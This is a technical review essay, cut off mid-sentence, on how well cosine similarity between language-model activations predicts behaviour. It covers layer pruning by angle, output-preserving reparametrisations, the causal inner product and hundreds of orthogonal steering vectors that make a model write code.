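*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice et al., 2026) turns activations through full circles in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and measures how fast the output of one or more layers changes at each angle. When the activations were turned in random directions, this speed was low around the real activation and peaked at about 90° on either side. On circles through two real activations, the speed measured over several layers peaked between them, as expected if the two lay in separate stable regions.

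Synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance had no such barrier. The barrier's height was enough to tell real pairs from synthetic ones, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.98 depending on the model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But when Finlayson and colleagues examined single activations one layer at a time, real and synthetic activations had similar speeds. This seems to conflict with the early GPT-2 result, where random starting points had no plateau. That experiment measured the effect through the rest of the model, so the difference may take several layers to appear.

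In Llama, the region for English activations was also wider than those for Chinese or Greek ones, so how far an activation can turn before leaving its region probably depends on where it starts. Finlayson and colleagues used this to improve steering from English to Chinese. For each token, they chose the strength that moved its activation to the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring region. On web text, 6.6% of the model's top predictions were still non-Chinese tokens, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. This small improvement is evidence that the regions affect what the model writes and that a single angle doesn't suit every activation.

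It is less certain how well the exponent identifies a model's features. In preliminary searches for directions that maximise $p$, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found some with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva later tested J-lens, a method from Anthropic that gives each token in the vocabulary a direction inside the model. In Qwen3.6-27B, 100 pairs of J-lens directions for Chinese words did not appear privileged, while contrastive directions in the same model did. Because J-lens had otherwise seemed to work well, Ferreira da Silva took the result as a reason to trust both J-lens and the exponent test less.

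## Layers that barely turn the activation but matter when removed

Every layer of a model turns the activation. To make language models smaller and faster, researchers remove the layers whose outputs have the highest cosine similarity to their inputs, assuming that the model can do without layers that turn the activation only slightly. Removing a layer is the same as patching its input in place of its output at every token, so this practice directly tests whether a high cosine similarity means a small effect on the model's output.

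### Pruning by angle

An early version of the method is in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020), which drops a layer if the average cosine between its input and output is above a threshold. For large language models, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, define a score they call Block Influence:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_l\cdot x_{l+1}}{\|x_l\|\,\|x_{l+1}\|}\right].$$

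Here $x_l$ and $x_{l+1}$ are the activations before and after layer $l$, and the average is over the tokens of a set of sample texts, called the calibration set. The layers are ranked by this score, and the lowest-scoring ones are deleted.

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) removes a run of neighbouring layers instead, choosing the run of $n$ layers over which the last token's activation turns least. *What Matters in Transformers?* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also scores the attention and MLP parts of each layer separately.

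Gromov and colleagues justify the method by reasoning that if a layer's update is small, removing the layer barely changes the next layer's input, so the next layer's output should change only a little. They add that this change then passes through all the remaining layers, so removing an early layer should do more damage than removing a late one. The argument therefore limits the change in the next layer's output but not in the final output.

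Deep layers also tend to get low scores whatever they compute. Men and colleagues attribute this to norms growing with depth in pre-norm models. In a newly initialised model, where the norm grows roughly as $\sqrt l$ with depth $l$, adding an orthogonal update of norm 1 gives a cosine of $\sqrt{l/(l+1)}$ between the old state and the new one, which is 0.87 at $l = 3$ and 0.98 at $l = 30$. Men and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers may therefore have a smaller role. But the calculation uses only the length of the update, so its content could still matter a great deal.

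The last layer is an exception they found themselves. Removing it from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, and removing just its MLP raised it to 12.35. The measured angle mostly reflects this importance, since Gromov and colleagues found that runs of layers including the last one usually turn the activation about as much as any others.

### Results that depend on the test

Pruning by angle works well on many benchmarks. Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from four Llama-2 and Baichuan2 models, which kept 85% to 92% of their average score, more than under three other pruning methods. Gromov and colleagues could remove roughly half the layers of Llama-2-70B before its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell sharply to the level of guessing. The Qwen models' accuracy collapsed after they lost about 20% of their layers.

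Attention layers seem especially easy to remove. When He and colleagues dropped half of the attention layers in Llama-2-70B, performance fell by 2.4%. In a later version of the work, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the loss for LLaMA-3-70B was 1.8%, but dropping MLP layers was catastrophic. They also found redundant attention layers in randomly initialised models, so some of the redundancy must come from the architecture rather than training.

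Removing the same layers can barely change a model's score on one test but ruin its score on another. When Men and colleagues removed layers from Llama-2-7B, its MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on XSum, a summarisation test, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. They suspect that errors accumulate when a model has to write text. In a compressed copy of the same model, removing 9 of the 32 layers left the MMLU score at 43 but raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8. Gromov and colleagues likewise found that Llama-2-70B got worse at grade-school maths (GSM8K) and common-sense reasoning (HellaSwag) as soon as they removed any layers.

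### Removing one layer at a time

A pruned model with a good average score could still have lost some important layers. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, therefore removed single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and measured accuracy on ten datasets. They define the relevance of layer $l$ as

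$$1 - \frac{\max(A_{-l} - r,\ 0)}{\max(A - r,\ 0)},$$

where $A$ is the full model's accuracy, $A_{-l}$ is its accuracy without the layer, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. Suppose a model gets 65% on a test with four options and 45% without some layer. Guessing gives 25%, so the layer's relevance is $1 - 20/40 = 0.5$. The score is 1 if the model falls to guessing and negative if removing the layer helps.

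Cosine similarity misleads most clearly at layer 16 of OLMo. The layer barely turns the activation, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets and reduced accuracy to chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The 66% must be a relative loss, because several of the datasets have only two options, and a model that falls to chance on those loses at most 50 percentage points.

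For a wider test, they compared each layer's cosine score (one minus the cosine) with the change in accuracy on each dataset when that layer was removed. A correlation of −1 would mean that the score predicted the change perfectly, with accuracy falling linearly as the removed layer's score rose.

| Model | Correlation | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | −0.46 | 21% |
| Mistral | −0.23 | 5% |
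| OLMo | −0.15 | 2% |

These figures exclude the first two and last two layers of each model, which are easy to recognise as important. Including them might well have strengthened the correlations, but it is harder to choose which of the 28 layers in between to prune.

Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the cosine gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This sounds worse than it is, because it includes ranks that are only one place out, which hardly matters. A random ranking of 28 layers would miss a layer's exact rank 96.4% of the time. I'd put more weight on the correlations and on the 53.6% of ranks they count as substantially wrong, though they don't state how far out a rank has to be to count.

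This comparison is somewhat unfair to cosine similarity. On four of the datasets, accuracy depends only on whether the model predicts the last token of each example, which may be a noisy measure of what a layer contributes. On the multiple-choice tests, the cosine and accuracy scores also came from differently worded prompts, though the wording probably matters little because the cosine scores were almost the same on every dataset.

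The cosine's stability across tasks is a larger problem, because the effect of removing a layer varies a lot between them. Removing OLMo's layer 14 reduced accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a set of maths problems, but by only about 1% on the programming tasks in CodeAlpaca. Removing Mistral's layer 23 raised accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25% and lowered it on CodeAlpaca by about 6%. A score that is nearly the same for both tasks can't predict both results. Kim and colleagues, cited in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), similarly found that which layers seem redundant in Llama and Qwen models can change substantially with the objective used to identify them.

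In Pythia, layers 17 to 31 all look nearly irrelevant by cosine similarity, but removing some of them hurts performance significantly. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* classes late layers as idle, such as layers 23 to 28 in one of its examples, but removing some of these could also hurt performance significantly.

### How later layers can amplify a small turn

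Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that a layer can have an arbitrarily low cosine score and still be essential. For any labelled dataset with no repeated inputs and any $\epsilon > 0$, they show that some transformer labels every example correctly but gets every example wrong when a particular middle layer is removed, even though that layer's cosine score is $\epsilon$, the lowest in the model.

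The simplest version of their construction has three layers and three coordinates. The first two coordinates are the logits of answers A and B, and the third has no effect on the answer. With convenient numbers, and leaving out normalisation, it works like this:

| | Full model | Without layer 2 | Cosine of the layer's input and output in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | |
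| After layer 1 | (0, 1, 100) | (0, 1, 100) | 0.01 |
| After layer 2 | (1, 1, 100) | | 0.99995 |
| After layer 3 | (101, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.01 |

Layer 1 adds 100 to the third coordinate. Layer 2 adds 1 to the first, which turns the activation by only 0.6° because the third coordinate is so large. Layer 3 multiplies the first coordinate by 101 and subtracts 100 from the third. In the full model, the logit for A is 100 higher than the logit for B. Without layer 2, the first coordinate is zero when it reaches layer 3, so multiplying it has no effect, and the logit for B is 1 higher than the logit for A.

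Cosine similarity ranks the three layers in the wrong order for pruning. Layers 1 and 3 each turn the activation by almost 90°, mostly because layer 1 adds a number to the third coordinate and layer 3 removes it, which doesn't affect the answer. Without layer 1, the third coordinate would end at −100 instead of 0, but the logits would stay at 101 and 1.

The general proof extends this to any number of classes by giving each class its own coordinates. Hinostroza and colleagues argue that the construction still works with normalisation layers, because one can choose their gains and biases to cancel the normalisation. They also point out that many moderately large coordinates could replace the single huge one.

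The theorem shows that such transformers exist, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce them, and the transformer in the proof memorises its dataset. Trained models do have some of the properties that make this possible. In GPT-2 and XLNet, as described earlier, zeroing the coordinates that dominated the cosine had little effect on the output. Later layers can also enlarge small differences, as they do at the edge of an activation plateau.

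Hinostroza and colleagues give OLMo's layer 16 as an example of this "snowball effect". Their evidence is that the layer has a low cosine score and a large effect on accuracy. Amplification by later layers would produce that result, but so could a small update along a direction to which the output is very sensitive. In the two-token example, a turn of 4.6° reversed the prediction with no later layers. To distinguish the two explanations, one would have to remove layer 16 and measure how the difference from the normal activation grows through the layers that follow.

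### Choosing eight layers to remove

Hinostroza and colleagues tested whether a better score also leads to better pruning. They removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, rescoring every layer after each removal, and evaluated the result on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The full model averaged 70.0% accuracy. The columns differ in the data used to score the layers. The mixed set contains 10% of each benchmark's training data, and C4 is ordinary web text.

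| Score used to choose the layers | Each benchmark's own training set | Mixed set | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.5 | 65.0 | 50.2 |
| Cosine of layer input and output | 59.5 | 60.1 | 59.7 |
| Divergence between outputs with and without the layer | 57.4 | 55.4 | 57.6 |
| Perplexity | 54.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |

The accuracy score clearly beats the cosine when it is computed on examples of the tasks, but does much worse than the cosine without them. In the first two columns, it uses correct answers from the same benchmarks that provide the final test, whereas the cosine needs no answers. With C4, it can only measure whether the model predicts the last token of each text, and it ends up 9.5 points behind the cosine. Its results also depend on which benchmark is used. Scoring the layers on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, gave a mean of 63.2%, while PIQA, a test of physical common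 sense, gave 56.3%. The cosine stayed at about 60% with any calibration set.

The accuracy score also takes far more computing. One run over the calibration texts gives the cosine for every layer, but measuring accuracy takes a separate run for each layer removed. On one GPU, pruning a quarter of the model took 4.6 hours on average using the accuracy score and under 9 minutes using cosine.

Much of the accuracy score's advantage comes from measuring again after each removal. When Hinostroza and colleagues scored the layers only once, on each benchmark's own training set, and removed the lowest-scoring quarter together, the mean was 60.6% for accuracy and 59.9% for cosine. Measuring each layer's effect on the task directly was barely better than using the angle, because the effect of removing one layer depends on which others remain. In Mistral, for example, layer 17 was moderately important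 for MathInstruct at first, and became highly important once some later layers were gone. Removing eight Mistral layers chosen all at once by accuracy left the model with 22% on MathInstruct, compared with 44% when the scores were updated after each removal.

This may also be why the divergence between outputs did worse than the cosine in all three columns, even though it directly measures an effect on the output. A layer that changes the output least when removed alone isn't necessarily a good one to remove along with seven others. The divergence also rises with any change in the output, including changes that improve the answers.

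The choice of layers can affect scientific conclusions as well as the pruned model's accuracy. Gromov and colleagues took the immediate losses on GSM8K and HellaSwag as a sign that deep layers matter for reasoning. When Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaMA-3-8B and chose layers by accuracy, the model kept over 75% accuracy on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers removed, and lost little on GSM8K after the first two removals. Some of the original drop therefore came from removing the wrong layers. Removing layers one at a time instead of in a contiguous run may also explain part of the difference, since it made the HellaSwag drop less abrupt even when layers were chosen by cosine.

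### Where the angle is good enough

Cosine pruning is much better than removing layers blindly. In the LLaMA-3-8B experiment, removing a quarter of the layers at random gave a mean accuracy of 37.5%, 22 points lower than cosine pruning. Random choices can include the first few layers, which probably explains part of that gap. But Gromov and colleagues found that, without any retraining, choosing layers by angle also did far better than a more sensible rule, which removes the deepest layers except the last.

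A little retraining after pruning, known as healing, makes the choice of layers less important. With healing, removing the deepest layers worked nearly as well as choosing layers by angle. Hinostroza and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on each benchmark's training set. With a quarter of the layers removed, choosing them by cosine worked almost as well as choosing them by the accuracy score, with mean accuracies of 72.6% and 73.2%. With half removed, the cosine did clearly worse, at 53.6% against 60.9%. The researchers chose the best stopping point for each model using its test results, so these figures are somewhat too high.

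The angle may also be useful for deciding which layers to train. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) compares each layer's cosine similarity with its empirical Fisher score, a gradient-based estimate of how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in the layer's weights. In three Llama models and Mistral-7B, layers that turned the activation more tended to have higher Fisher scores, with strong rank correlations on both maths and code. But a low Fisher score doesn't show that the model can do without the layer, because removing a layer is a much bigger change than slightly adjusting its weights.

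## Models with the same outputs and different cosines

One can also alter a model so that every output stays the same and check whether the cosines change, rather than altering an activation and measuring the effect on the output. If a cosine changes, two models with identical behaviour have different values of it, so nobody can work out the behaviour from that value alone. This argument requires no experiment, only a change that preserves the outputs and alters the cosine. Whether such a change exists depends on where in the network the cosine comes from.

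### Cosines between unembeddings

The argument is simplest for the rows of the unembedding. *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) proves that a high cosine between the rows for "dog" and "cat" does not imply that the model gives the two words similar probabilities.

Add the same vector $v$ to every row. The logit of token $i$ changes from $w_i\cdot h$ to $w_i\cdot h + v\cdot h$, and the extra term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax:

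$$\frac{e^{(w_i+v)\cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{(w_j+v)\cdot h}} = \frac{e^{v\cdot h}\,e^{w_i\cdot h}}{e^{v\cdot h}\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h}} = p_i .$$

No probability changes for any text. But cosines depend on angles at the origin, and adding $v$ moves the rows relative to the origin. Nielsen gives this example:

| Vector added to every row | Row for A | Row for B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.8 |
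| (−0.75, −0.75) | (0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | −1 |
| (−1.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | (−0.75, 0.75) | 1 |

The difference between the rows is (0.5, −0.5) in every case, and the log odds of A against B depend only on that difference and the state. The first shift puts the origin halfway between the two rows, so they point in opposite directions. The second makes them point in the same direction, with one three times as long as the other. Similar shifts exist for any two rows that differ, in any number of dimensions, but no single shift can do this for every pair.

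### Centring and unit length

Subtracting the average row from every row before taking cosines removes the effect of any added $v$. Nielsen shows that this isn't enough, using an example with five labels. Three of the centred rows are (−0.9, 0.3), (−1, 0) and (−0.9, −0.3), and the other two are (1.4, 1) and (1.4, −1).

The rows (−0.9, 0.3) and (−0.9, −0.3) have a cosine of 0.8, but their labels can never tie for first place. Their logits are equal only at states $(a, 0)$. If $a$ is negative, the row (−1, 0) between them has a higher logit, and if $a$ is positive, the two rows on the right have higher logits. The rows (−0.9, 0.3) and (1.4, 1) have a cosine of −0.6, but their labels tie for first place at the state (−0.7, 2.3), where both logits are 1.32 and the next highest is 0.7.

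Giving every row unit length as well doesn't fix this. In another of Nielsen's examples, with six labels, two rows with a cosine of −0.8 can tie for first place, but two with a cosine of 0.8 can't, again because another row lies between those two. Unit length does let the cosine limit the log odds between two labels. If their rows have cosine $c$, the rows differ by a vector of norm $\sqrt{2-2c}$, and the log odds can't exceed that norm times the norm of the state. But with a cosine of 0.8 and a state of norm 100, this limit still allows log odds of 63.

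Both examples have only two dimensions, where a third row can easily lie between two others. They show that a high cosine guarantees nothing about which labels are likely together, but they don't show how often it misleads in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

*What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026), a later version of the work, shows which cosines are informative. For a softmax model, they are the cosines between all the differences of unembeddings, such as between $w_A - w_B$ and $w_A - w_C$. Token A ranks above token B when $(w_A - w_B)\cdot h$ is positive, so the directions of the differences determine which rankings of the tokens are possible, but not which ranking the model gives for a particular text or how large the probabilities are.

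The original cosines between unembeddings are informative for another kind of classifier. A sigmoid classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, based only on the sign of $w_i\cdot h$. Nielsen and Grivas show that, in this case, the cosines determine which combinations of labels the model can produce.

### Stretching the final states

Nielsen's proof does not cover hidden states, as Nielsen points out. Adding $v$ to every final state adds $w_i\cdot v$ to the logit of token $i$. This amount differs between tokens, so the output changes.

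Hidden states need a different change. In a model with RMSNorm and two coordinates, multiply the first entry of the last normalisation's gain by 10, and divide the first entry of every unembedding row by 10. As matrices, these are $\mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ and its inverse. Here is the effect on two states and one token:

| | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| First state after the gain | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
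| Second state after the gain | (1, −1) | (10, −1) |
| Cosine of the two states | 0 | 0.98 |
| Unembedding of the token | (2, 3) | (0.2, 3) |
| Logit of the token for each state | 5 and −1 | 5 and −1 |

The two states were at right angles and are now 11° apart, but the logits for every token are the same. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) gives the general rule that, for any invertible matrix $D$, replacing $h$ with $Dh$ and the matrix $W$ that multiplies it with $WD^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged, because $WD^{-1}Dh = Wh$.

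Cain applied such changes to two small image classifiers. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the logits moved by at most 0.000015, which is rounding error, while the cosine between two hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average change was 0.05. In both networks, the sets of ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after the change had an average overlap of 0.72, which is the number of neighbours in both sets divided by the number in either. This corresponds to replacing between one and two of the ten neighbours, although Cain interprets it as a change in 28% of them. These numbers depend on the matrices Cain chose, and a more extreme $D$ could distort the cosines much further.

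### Where the argument applies

The altered gain does not affect cosines measured before it. The residual stream is the same in both models because they differ only in weights that come after it. Mudarisov and colleagues compared final states from web texts using activations from just before the last normalisation, so this alteration would not change their cosines.

Later weights generally can't undo a stretch of the whole residual stream, because the stretch changes the norms of different states by different factors and each normalisation layer divides by the norm. The exception, described earlier, is a constant added to every entry, which LayerNorm removes. If we add 10 to every entry of each token's input vector, and so to every later state, the cosine between the states (3, 1, −1, −3) and (1, 3, −3, −1) rises from 0.6 to 0.98 and the output doesn't change.

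*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the same point about attention. An attention head compares a query vector from one token with a key vector from another, using their dot product. If we multiply every key by an invertible matrix and every query by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, all the dot products stay the same. The cosines between keys can change even though the residual stream doesn't. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions. This restricts which matrices preserve the dot products, but the remaining ones can still stretch some directions more than others.

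KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity with other keys. As Yao and colleagues note, it could therefore discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. They object to explaining KeyDiff's success by the angles between keys, since the attention computation doesn't depend on those angles, but they don't dispute that the method works in practice.

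### How much the outputs determine

If two models give the same probabilities for every input, and their final states and differences of unembeddings span the whole space, then one model's final states are an invertible linear map of the other's. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews this theorem, which is known as an identifiability result. Language models can easily meet the spanning condition because they have many more tokens than dimensions.

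The outputs therefore determine any property of the final states that every invertible linear map preserves, such as whether a linear classifier can separate two groups of states. These maps can change cosine similarity.

Real models never match exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between two models doesn't guarantee that their states are close to linear maps of each other. They place each final state near the unembedding of its correct label, then build a second model in which the labels have swapped places. Both models favour the same first choice but rank the other labels differently. As the unembeddings get longer, both models become nearly certain of the first choice, so the other labels contribute little to the KL divergence. In a simulation, raising the norm of the unembeddings from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. The mean canonical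 correlation, which is 1 when one set of states is an invertible linear map of the other, stayed at about 0.001.

They saw a similar swap in trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional final states. One classifier placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and another placed them between automobiles and horses. The two had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. The pair shows that equally good models can arrange their states differently, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1 nats, so their outputs were not nearly identical.

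Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between output distributions, based on how differences in log probability vary across inputs and labels. If this distance is $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. This bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is about 0.0001 in 4,096 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 models weren't close enough even with only two dimensions.

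*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* gives a simpler result, that the two models' final states are close to linear maps of each other if the average squared difference between their centred logits is small enough. A small KL divergence guarantees much less, because its bound on the squared logit difference contains the factor $4(\ln\tau)^2/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a lower limit on every probability. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 0.00002 and the factor is at least 23 million, so even at a KL divergence of 0.001 nats the bound is over 23,000.

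This matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. When a linear classifier could recover a concept from the teacher's states, students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved that concept much better than students trained on KL divergence did. But even if a student's states were a perfect linear map of the teacher's, the cosines between the student's states could be quite different from those between the teacher's.

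### Choosing a geometry

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that training depends on the final states and unembeddings only through the probabilities, so it doesn't determine a unique way to measure angles. They propose choosing one that makes concepts orthogonal when they can vary independently. Language and gender qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of English or French with male or female. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian don't qualify, because a word can't undergo both at once.

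They call an inner product with this property a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on an independent one. This leads to

$$\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are differences of unembeddings and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. The rule about orthogonality still leaves as many free parameters as there are dimensions. Park and colleagues choose the simplest setting and say that they have no principle for preferring it.

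This inner product solves the problem of invariance. Adding $v$ to every unembedding doesn't alter $\Sigma$ or any difference. If we multiply every unembedding by an invertible matrix $A$, then $\Sigma$ becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, and

$$(Aa)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} (Ab) = a^\top\Sigma^{-1}b .$$

The matching inner product for final states is $h_1^\top\Sigma h_2$, which equals the covariance of the two states' logits across the vocabulary. The adjusted cosine of two final states is therefore the Pearson correlation between their logits. This correlation can change only if the outputs change, but it gives a token with negligible probability as much weight as the most probable token.

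Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as different verb forms. They also used this inner product to turn a difference of unembeddings into a steering direction. Adding the male-to-female direction to the final state after "Long live the" made "queen" more likely than "king" without changing the relative odds of "King" and "king". They didn't extend the method to intermediate layers.

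The near-orthogonality is weak evidence that this geometry is meaningful. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, applied the same adjustment to a later version of the experiments on Gemma-2B. Words for joy were roughly orthogonal to those for sadness, although opposites would be expected to have a negative cosine. Categories of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" gave similar results, and so did an untrained unembedding with random entries. The causal inner product is equivalent to the ordinary dot product after each vector is multiplied by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. This multiplication gives the unembeddings equal variance in all directions, and in thousands of dimensions most vectors are then nearly orthogonal whatever they represent.

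A commenter pointed out that some of these plots use axes computed from the same words they display, so it's unclear what either the original or the nonsense version should have looked like. The steering result doesn't depend on those plots. Researchers still use the method, for example to compare concepts across languages in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026).

### What training selects

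Training produces only one of the equivalent models that the invariance argument treats as possible, and it may favour some over others. Weight decay, for instance, penalises large weights, so it can penalise one model more than another with the same outputs. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model. They ask only that researchers show the angles are stable across training runs before treating them as more than a product of one run.

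This reply works for a single model. An experimenter can measure how well the cosine predicts that model's output, as Mudarisov and colleagues did for final states, and rely on it to that extent. The cosine is then informative because of those measurements, which would have to be repeated after retraining.

There is also good evidence that training favours some arrangements. The cosines between nouns agreed fairly well across the models that Schiekiera and colleagues tested, which would be very unlikely if each model's arrangement were arbitrary. In experiments on synthetic data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar representations, but they measured similarity up to a linear map, so their result doesn't show that the cosines agreed.

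The agreement is only partial, though. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* compares ten CIFAR-10 classifiers that differ only in their random seed. Some classes were neighbours in all ten, while others had different neighbours from run to run. This may be because separating very similar classes would hurt performance, while the other classes can be arranged in several ways that work equally well.

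## Vectors at wide angles with the same effect

Two vectors with a low cosine similarity can still have the same effect on the output. In the contrived two-token example, two activations pointed in nearly opposite directions and gave identical outputs. Steering vectors provide examples from real language models, because an experimenter can search for orthogonal vectors that have the same effect.

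### More than 800 orthogonal vectors for writing code

In 2024, a researcher reported more than 800 mutually orthogonal steering vectors that each made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in code. The model is small, and its activations have 2,048 dimensions. The first vector came from MELBO, a method that searches for the directions that most change later activations. It had norm 7, and adding it at layer 8 made the model answer a plain English question with a Python class.

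To find the next vector, the researcher ran the model with the first vector added and saved the activations at layer 16, averaged over the prompt's tokens. The researcher then used gradient descent to adjust a new vector until adding it at layer 8 produced nearly the same average at layer 16. After every step, the researcher removed the new vector's components along every earlier vector, which kept it orthogonal to them apart from rounding errors. Repeating this gave 1,558 vectors before the new ones shrank to zero.

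The researcher mainly checked the vectors by reading what the model wrote. Most vectors up to the high 800s produced code, usually Python but sometimes another language such as JavaScript. After about the 1,030th, most did not. The researcher also measured the KL divergence between the output distributions under each new vector and under the original, at the last token of one prompt. It stayed close to zero until about the 700th vector and then fluctuated.

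In a later comment, the researcher called these KL plots slightly misleading. The plot for code roughly showed where the vectors stopped working. For two other behaviours, about 800 vectors also seemed to work, but the plots didn't show where they stopped working. A vector can evidently change the probabilities of the next token and still produce the same kind of answer.

The new vectors were also much longer than the original, with norms of about 20. When the researcher shortened some of them to norm 7, the model stopped writing code. So the cosine of zero correctly indicates that these vectors are not interchangeable with the original at equal length.

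### One shared direction or several routes

The simplest explanation is that only one direction $d$ matters, and each vector has a small component along it. The rest of the vector would lie in directions that have no effect on the later layers. Orthogonal vectors can fit this explanation only if the component is very small. The squared cosines between $d$ and a set of mutually orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so if 800 of them have the same cosine with $d$, it is at most $1/\sqrt{800} \approx 0.035$. With norm 20, each vector then has a component of at most 0.71 along $d$.

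That claim implies that a vector of length 0.71 along $d$ should be enough to make the model write code, and that random vectors should sometimes work too. In 2,048 dimensions, the component of a random vector of norm 20 along $d$ has a standard deviation of 0.44, so about one in 18 random vectors would have a component above 0.71.

The average of the first 20 vectors did not make the model write code, which is evidence against this explanation. Averaging keeps the shared component in full, so the average should have worked as well as any single vector. A commenter pointed out that averaging $n$ orthogonal vectors of equal norm divides the norm by $\sqrt n$, which leaves about 4.5 here. When the researcher multiplied the averages by $\sqrt n$ to restore their length, the model did write code. Length therefore matters in a way that a single component along $d$ doesn't capture, possibly because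 a short vector leaves the activation on its plateau.

Another explanation is that the model can produce the same behaviour in several ways. Code is common in training data and has to combine with many other features, so the model might represent it redundantly. The researcher suggested this but doubted that a model would need 800 copies. A third possibility is that the vectors are artefacts of the search, and work only because they push activations far outside their normal range. The researcher's main argument against this was that the vectors also worked on other prompts.

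A second commenter found that different coding vectors produced activations at layer 16 with high cosine similarity to one another, while random vectors produced activations with low similarity. This shows that orthogonal changes at layer 8 can become similar changes by layer 16. It doesn't explain how, because the search selected vectors for that similarity.

A better way to distinguish the explanations would be to split each vector into its part along the average direction of several hundred of them and the remainder. If there is one shared direction, the part along the average, though short, should produce code by itself, and the remainder should not. If the remainder still works, one could disable the attention heads and MLPs that carry one vector's effect and test another vector, which should keep working if it uses a separate route. To test whether the vectors are artefacts, the researcher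 proposed checking whether any of their directions are strongly present when the model writes code without steering.

### Steering vectors from different methods

Researchers have since found low cosines between steering vectors without deliberately making them orthogonal. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and steered them to mention the hint in their reasoning. Two of their four methods for building the vectors took differences between mean activations, and the other two used gradient descent to make suitable completions more likely. In Gemma-3 12B on MMLU questions, vectors from all four methods raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points.

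The vectors from gradient descent were almost orthogonal to the mean differences, with cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value. However, Nguyen and colleagues report these cosines for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the mean-difference vector raised the share by only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. The clear effect on MMLU therefore comes from different vectors than the near-zero cosines. Tripling the length of the mean-difference vector also hardly changed the effect on MMLU, so that effect may not depend much on the exact direction.

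They also found the reverse in Qwen-3.5 9B, where vectors built from different sets of questions had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, far above chance, but steering had almost no effect on two of the three sets.

Two other studies compare what happens inside the model. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares vectors from different methods that steer at every layer. It reports low cosines between them, even at layers where the resulting activations closely match those produced by a prompt. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) finds that refusal vectors with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42 work through largely the same connections, which suggests that these refusal vectors share a route rather than using several separate ones.

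### Directions without effect and directions without use

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents. For a small change $v$ to the activation on prompt $x$, the logits change by about $J(x)v$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of their first derivatives. If some other vector $v_0$ satisfies $J(x)v_0 = 0$, then

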